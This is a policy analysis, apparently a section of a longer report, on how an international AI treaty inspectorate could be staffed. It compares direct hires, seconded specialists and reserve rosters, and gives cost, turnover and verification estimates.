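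The most serious objection is that the United States and China may trust only their own people. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), the draft treaty published by MIRI, would require inspectors "representing the U.S. and the PRC" to approve every permitted training run above 10²² operations. These inspectors would work on site, and either side could withhold approval. The two countries would also supply auditors to work inside high-risk organisations. Everyone would know whom these people served, so nobody would have to believe they were neutral. The United States and the Soviet Union verified their missile treaties in much the same way, by inspecting each other.

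Having two rival states inspect each other can work when both have equal rights to inspect. But in an AI treaty with more members, the others would have to take the word of one of the two rivals, and would have no neutral finding to rely on when the rivals disagreed. Either rival could also delay the other's training runs for reasons unrelated to the treaty. It would be better for an international employee to lead the inspection and sign the findings, while both rivals could send observers with each team and attach their objections to the report.

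### Routine checks of chips and sites

Inspectors could start this work with existing methods. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as deployable now, but labour-intensive and unable to monitor a site continuously. Inspectors would compare chips with the owner's register, and Scher and colleagues propose that states update this register every 90 days. Inspectors could also compare a building with its plans to check for hidden rooms that could hold undeclared chips, a method that *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) borrows from the IAEA.

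Inspecting data centres is also a job for direct hires, but they should be experienced data-centre technicians rather than AI researchers. Their knowledge would go out of date slowly, and they would learn what is normal at each site through repeated visits. State-funded experts would bring few skills that the inspectorate couldn't recruit for itself, and some of the states funding them would like to know where a rival's data centres are vulnerable. Company secondees would learn how much computing power a competitor had. Roster members could help at busy times, but they would not know the sites.

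The number of inspectors would depend mainly on whether they visited sites or lived near them. Suppose the treaty covered 50 data centres and two inspectors spent a week on each visit, including travel. Four visits a year to each site would take 400 person-weeks, or about nine inspectors working 44 weeks a year. But Scher and colleagues expect inspectors would have to monitor chips on site continuously until remote monitoring became reliable, unless the owners switched the chips off. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps two resident inspectors at every commercial nuclear power plant. The same staffing at 50 data centres would take 100 inspectors.

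Even with travel and overheads, permanent inspectors would cost little compared with what they were inspecting, though governments may object to paying for so many and prefer to lend technicians. A hundred inspectors on the OPCW's P-3 pay would together take home less than $10 million a year. Scher and colleagues put the price of 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips at about $500,000 in 2025, so the chips in one data centre with 100,000 of them would cost about $3.1 billion.

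Equipment could also reduce the number of resident inspectors. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests that both sides jointly watch the entrances that chips pass through, and that inspectors install their own cameras inside. Any remaining residents should move to another site every year or two, before they become too friendly with the people they inspect.

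### Analysis of training code and logs

Reading a developer's code is the hardest job to staff, because the best-informed people are the ones the developer would least want to let in. A company secondee would understand the newest training methods but could take the developer's methods back to their employer. A state-funded expert might know almost as much, and the donor state's companies and armed forces would both be interested in what the expert learned. A roster member would return to an ordinary job within weeks of reading the code. Anthropic itself says that an evaluator should hold no shares in the company under evaluation. For a treaty inspector, that rule should also cover shares in the company's competitors.

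Direct hires should therefore read the code, with borrowed specialists to advise them. But if a direct hire's knowledge lost half its value every year, it would average only 14% of its full value over ten years without a break. Spending six months in a university or public laboratory after every three years of inspecting would raise the average to 42%, if each placement brought the inspector fully up to date. A secondee who stays for two years would average 54%, so a developer might still hide something from a direct hire that a current practitioner would spot.

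Reviewers have an advantage because checking a method is easier than inventing it. Scher and colleagues propose a list of approved training techniques, and inspectors would verify that the code used nothing else. A reviewer could notice an unfamiliar technique without understanding it and refuse to approve the run until the developer had explained it. Under a treaty without such a list, inspectors could follow Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) by having developers make specific safety claims and then trying to verify or disprove them. Testing a claim such as "we never rewarded the model for hiding its reasoning" takes less knowledge than understanding everything the company does. Neither method would catch every deception, so reviewers would sometimes need to show a suspicious passage to a specialist.

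### Building verification tools

Inspectors would need software to search logs and repeat parts of a training run, and perhaps devices to monitor chips. Much of this doesn't exist yet. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites a framework by Brundage and colleagues whose highest level of assurance includes short-notice inspections, destructive testing of sample chips and continuous monitoring to detect deception. They consider that level "not yet technically and organizationally feasible".

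State-funded experts and company secondees are best suited to building inspection tools. They could bring rare engineering skills to a fixed-term project and build most tools without seeing any company's secrets. Doubts about their loyalty would also do less damage, because a tool is easier for others to test than an inspector's private judgement. Direct hires would take longer to recruit and might have nothing to do when the project ended. Roster members could test a tool for a week or two but would seldom have time to build one.

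A lender could still hide a function in the tool, as American technicians reportedly did with UNSCOM's cameras. The best protection is to let rivals examine everything. American and Chinese engineers could both check the full design, and the inspectorate's own staff could then build the final version from the published code and install it themselves. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) discusses how research on verification tools could earn both countries' trust. At least one direct hire should work on each tool from the beginning, so that someone can maintain it after the borrowed engineers leave.

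### Challenge inspections

A challenge inspection might need many people at once. If a state suspected a rival of splitting an illegal training run among ten data centres, visiting them one after another would give the owner time to alter the logs at the later sites. Inspecting all ten at once with teams of eight would require 80 people within days. The draft by Scher and colleagues suggests that inspectors should be able to reach any large group of chips within 12 hours of landing at an international airport, so travel would not be the main delay.

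An inspectorate could not keep 80 people waiting for such an event. It could send two direct hires to each site and take the other 60 from a roster. If each member had an even chance of being free, regardless of who else was free, a roster of 120 would supply 60 people on average but fall short almost half the time. A roster of 140 would supply at least 60 about 96% of the time.

State-funded experts already working at the inspectorate could join the teams, but there would be too few of them. Company secondees would be a poor choice for an inspection that might accuse a competitor. Governments and employers could refuse to release experts on a roster if the accused state were an ally or an important customer.

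The inspectorate should recruit its roster mainly from universities, public computing centres and its own former staff, and require employers to agree in advance to release them. It could pay each member for staying trained and available. At $10,000 a year each, 140 members would cost $1.4 million, about as much as the take-home pay of 14 P-3 inspectors. A government could still keep its citizens at home, so no single country should supply more than a small share of the roster.

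### How a mixed inspectorate could fail

An inspectorate that followed these choices would rely on direct hires for decisions and the most secret material, on borrowed specialists for advice and tools, and on a roster for extra staff. The direct hires might not understand what the specialists told them. They would then sign conclusions they could not defend, and the specialists would in effect make the decisions.

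National nuclear regulators face the same danger. An IAEA safety guide says they should keep enough staff of their own to decide when they need outside experts and to judge whether the advice is adequate, and that they should not delegate their core functions. An AI inspectorate therefore needs some AI specialists among its direct hires. With two for each main subject, one could be away on a placement without leaving a gap.

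The inspectorate could test whether its staff can judge advice by giving a reviewer two analyses of the same practice training run, one with a serious planted error, and asking which to trust. Someone who was guessing would get five such tests right in a row only about 3% of the time.

States might also lend only people they could influence. Suppose a third of borrowed specialists would keep quiet about a violation to please their lender. An inspectorate that consulted one specialist would miss a third of the violations that only a specialist could spot. If it consulted two from unconnected lenders, both would stay silent in only one case in nine. Two from the same lender might well stay silent together, so the second would add little protection.

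An American and a Chinese specialist would make the most reliable pair, since neither government would want to cover up a violation by the other. But companies in each country would strongly resist showing their training code to a specialist from the other. The inspectorate could use such pairs to examine tools and logs, after removing sensitive details from the logs. For the code, it would have to rely more on direct hires from other countries, who are harder to find.

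Keeping secrets from the advisers may also lead them to give bad advice about evidence they cannot see. A reviewer who describes a piece of code to a specialist may leave out the line that matters. The inspectorate could let the specialist read a short passage at the site, under supervision and without taking notes. It should also record what each adviser could not see. Tom's Guide similarly says that the evaluators now working inside AI companies need to be able to explain what they couldn't check.

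Direct hires could also ignore advice that they understood. Apollo Research warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if the findings don't affect decisions. An inspection leader who rejects a specialist's written warning should therefore have to explain why in writing, and the head of the inspectorate should see both the warning and the reply.

### One hundred posts staffed in three ways

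The table compares three ways of filling 100 posts. Start dates are evenly staggered, and everyone spends their first six months in training. In the last two columns, a tenth of the direct hires leave for industry each year, while everyone on loan stays for the full two years.

| Staffing | Departures a year | In training at any time | Average service | Departures with losses to industry | In training with losses to industry |
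|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 two-year secondees | 50 | 25 | 1 year | 50 | 25 |
| 100 seven-year direct hires | 14.3 | 7.1 | 3.5 years | 19.9 | 9.9 |
| 70 ten-year direct hires and 30 two-year experts | 22 | 11 | 3.8 years | 26.1 | 13 |

The choice of 100 is arbitrary. An inspectorate twice as large would have twice as many departures and trainees, with the same average service.

Filling every post with two-year loans is clearly the worst option. The mixed design has more departures than seven-year direct hiring, and the 30 borrowed experts account for 15 of its 22 departures a year. If low turnover were the only aim, the best choice would be ten-year terms for all 100 people, with only ten departures a year. The mixed design's advantage is that its direct hires average five years' service while 30 other people have recent technical experience. If the borrowed experts mainly built tools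 and needed only a one-month course, about 5 people would be in training at any time, instead of the 11 in the table.

Some direct hires leave early for industry. If a is the share who do so each year, T is the limit in years and N is the number of posts, the total number of departures each year is N × a/(1 − e^(−aT)). The share of recruits who stay until the limit is e^(−aT). When a is 10%, half of recruits reach a seven-year limit and 37% reach a ten-year one.

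These losses weaken the case for long contracts, because most people would not complete them. The direct hires in the mixed design would average 4.2 years' service instead of five, and 11.1 would leave each year instead of seven. If better pay halved the share who left for industry, 8.9 would leave each year. Those who left early would also have the knowledge AI companies wanted most, so the loss of expertise would be greater than the number of departures indicates.

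### Contract terms

| Term | Direct hire | Borrowed specialist | Roster member |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection | Open competition run by the inspectorate | The inspectorate chooses among candidates from several lenders | The inspectorate tests applicants, with or without a government's nomination |
| Pay | Regular budget, with supplements for scarce skills from a common fund | Lender pays the inspectorate for the whole term in advance, and the inspectorate pays the expert | Yearly retainer and a daily rate from the inspectorate |
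| Access | Secret material needed for the person's own cases | Tools and edited records, with supervised access to short passages | Only what the inspection requires |
| Renewal | The inspectorate decides | The inspectorate decides, up to a limit fixed at the start | The inspectorate decides, and no recall during an inspection |
| Later jobs | Six months' paid gap before joining a company or government agency with an interest in past cases | Return to the lender, but no work on inspected companies for a year | No inspection of the member's own employer or its rivals |
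| Start dates | Equal yearly intakes | Half the specialists each year | Small intakes every year |

The inspected party's only say in choosing its inspectors should be a limited right to refuse individuals. CNA reported that experts doubt the independence of the evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI because the companies pick them. An inspectorate that asked several lenders for candidates could also leave a post empty if every candidate seemed too close to a lender.

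If lenders paid in advance, they could not end a secondment by withholding money. With 30 borrowed specialists on two-year terms, 15 would start each year, and covering their full terms at the OPCW's P-3 rate would cost lenders about $3 million a year. The lender should also promise to keep each person's old job open for the longest possible term, including any extension. Otherwise it could still force someone home by threatening to fill the post.

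Regular-budget pay would give direct hires less independence if only a few states paid into that budget. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, only members of the Executive Council, initially the United States and China, would fund the budget. An inspectorate paid for by the two countries it mainly inspected could run out of money as soon as it displeased one of them. Contributions from every member state would help, as would a reserve. A reserve covering a year's take-home pay for 70 direct hires at the P-3 rate would need about $6.9 million.

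The same draft would let the inspectorate's technical staff see training code and data under supervision, with a record of what they opened, and would forbid inspectors to take data away. Because reviewers would still remember what they read, the inspectorate could divide the material so that one reviewer sees how the developer chose the training data and another how it rewards the model. The team leader would need to know enough about both to notice inconsistencies between them.

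The six-month gap is a compromise. Some AI secrets would be out of date after six months, but not all, and a two-year gap would put off many good applicants. If a tenth of the 70 direct hires left for industry each year, paying six months' salary to everyone who left would cost between five and six extra salaries a year. It would be harder to hold lenders to their promise about later work, so only people with no lender to return to should handle the most secret material.

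### The first years

A new inspectorate might have to start work before it had trained any inspectors of its own. Scher and colleagues would give states 120 days after the treaty took effect to list their large groups of chips and move them to declared sites. An AI inspectorate that began hiring that day and, like the IAEA, needed more than 16 months to put new inspectors in the field would not have its own recruits ready until about a year after the deadline. Secondees could arrive much sooner, as they did at UNSCOM.

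States could shorten the gap by setting up a preparatory body while they are still ratifying the treaty, as they did for the CTBTO. They may have time. American and Chinese officials discussed an emergency channel for AI incidents in September 2026, but according to VOA it was still not operating in mid-November. The two governments also planned to discuss sharing ways to test advanced AI systems. A small joint group working on such tests could later supply an inspectorate with people who already know one another.

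The first direct hires should be people who can lead. IRDP's *Staffing, Training, and Technical Support*, which advises countries setting up a nuclear regulator, recommends managers and staff with broad experience of engineering and the earth sciences. An AI inspectorate could look for similar breadth, and former OPCW inspectors who had to leave under its seven-year limit would be a good source. They would have a lot to learn about AI but would already know how to question a host, protect evidence and write a finding.

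The inspectorate could then replace secondees gradually. For example, it could hire 14 people a year for five years and use secondees for the rest of its 100 staff. Half of the first secondees would serve for one year and half for two, and all later secondments would last two years.

| Year | Direct hires | Borrowed staff | New loans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 | 86 | 86 |
| 2 | 28 | 72 | 29 |
| 3 | 42 | 58 | 29 |
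| 4 | 56 | 44 | 15 |
| 5 | 70 | 30 | 15 |

Hiring 70 people within five years could cause a wave of departures like the OPCW's. To prevent this, the inspectorate could give half of each intake a five-year term and the other half a ten-year term. If nobody left early, seven people would leave every year from the end of the fifth year, and seven newcomers on ten-year terms would replace them. The shorter terms would suit code reviewers, whose knowledge goes out of date fastest.

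In the first year, each direct hire would be responsible for about six secondees, which is a lot for someone who is also new. The inspectorate should begin with simple checks and leave the most secret code until it has more staff of its own. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes trial inspections of only the largest data centres, designed to protect trade secrets. It reports that American drug companies lobbied against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention in the 1990s because they feared losing such secrets. A few trials without a leak might make AI companies less resistant to inspections.

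The greater danger is that the secondments would never end. Secondees cost the regular budget little, and a government with its own people inside the inspectorate may be slow to withdraw them. States should therefore agree on the yearly numbers, and on the money for direct hires, before the first secondee arrives. The inspectorate could report each year whether it was keeping to the plan. The OPCW Conference similarly asks its Director-General to forecast how many rehired inspectors the organisation will need.

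Some of the early secondees would be good candidates for permanent posts, and the inspectorate should be free to hire them without the lender's consent. But most early secondees would probably come from a few rich countries, which could then dominate the permanent staff too. The inspectorate could prevent this by reserving at least seven of the 14 places in each intake for people who had never been seconded to it.
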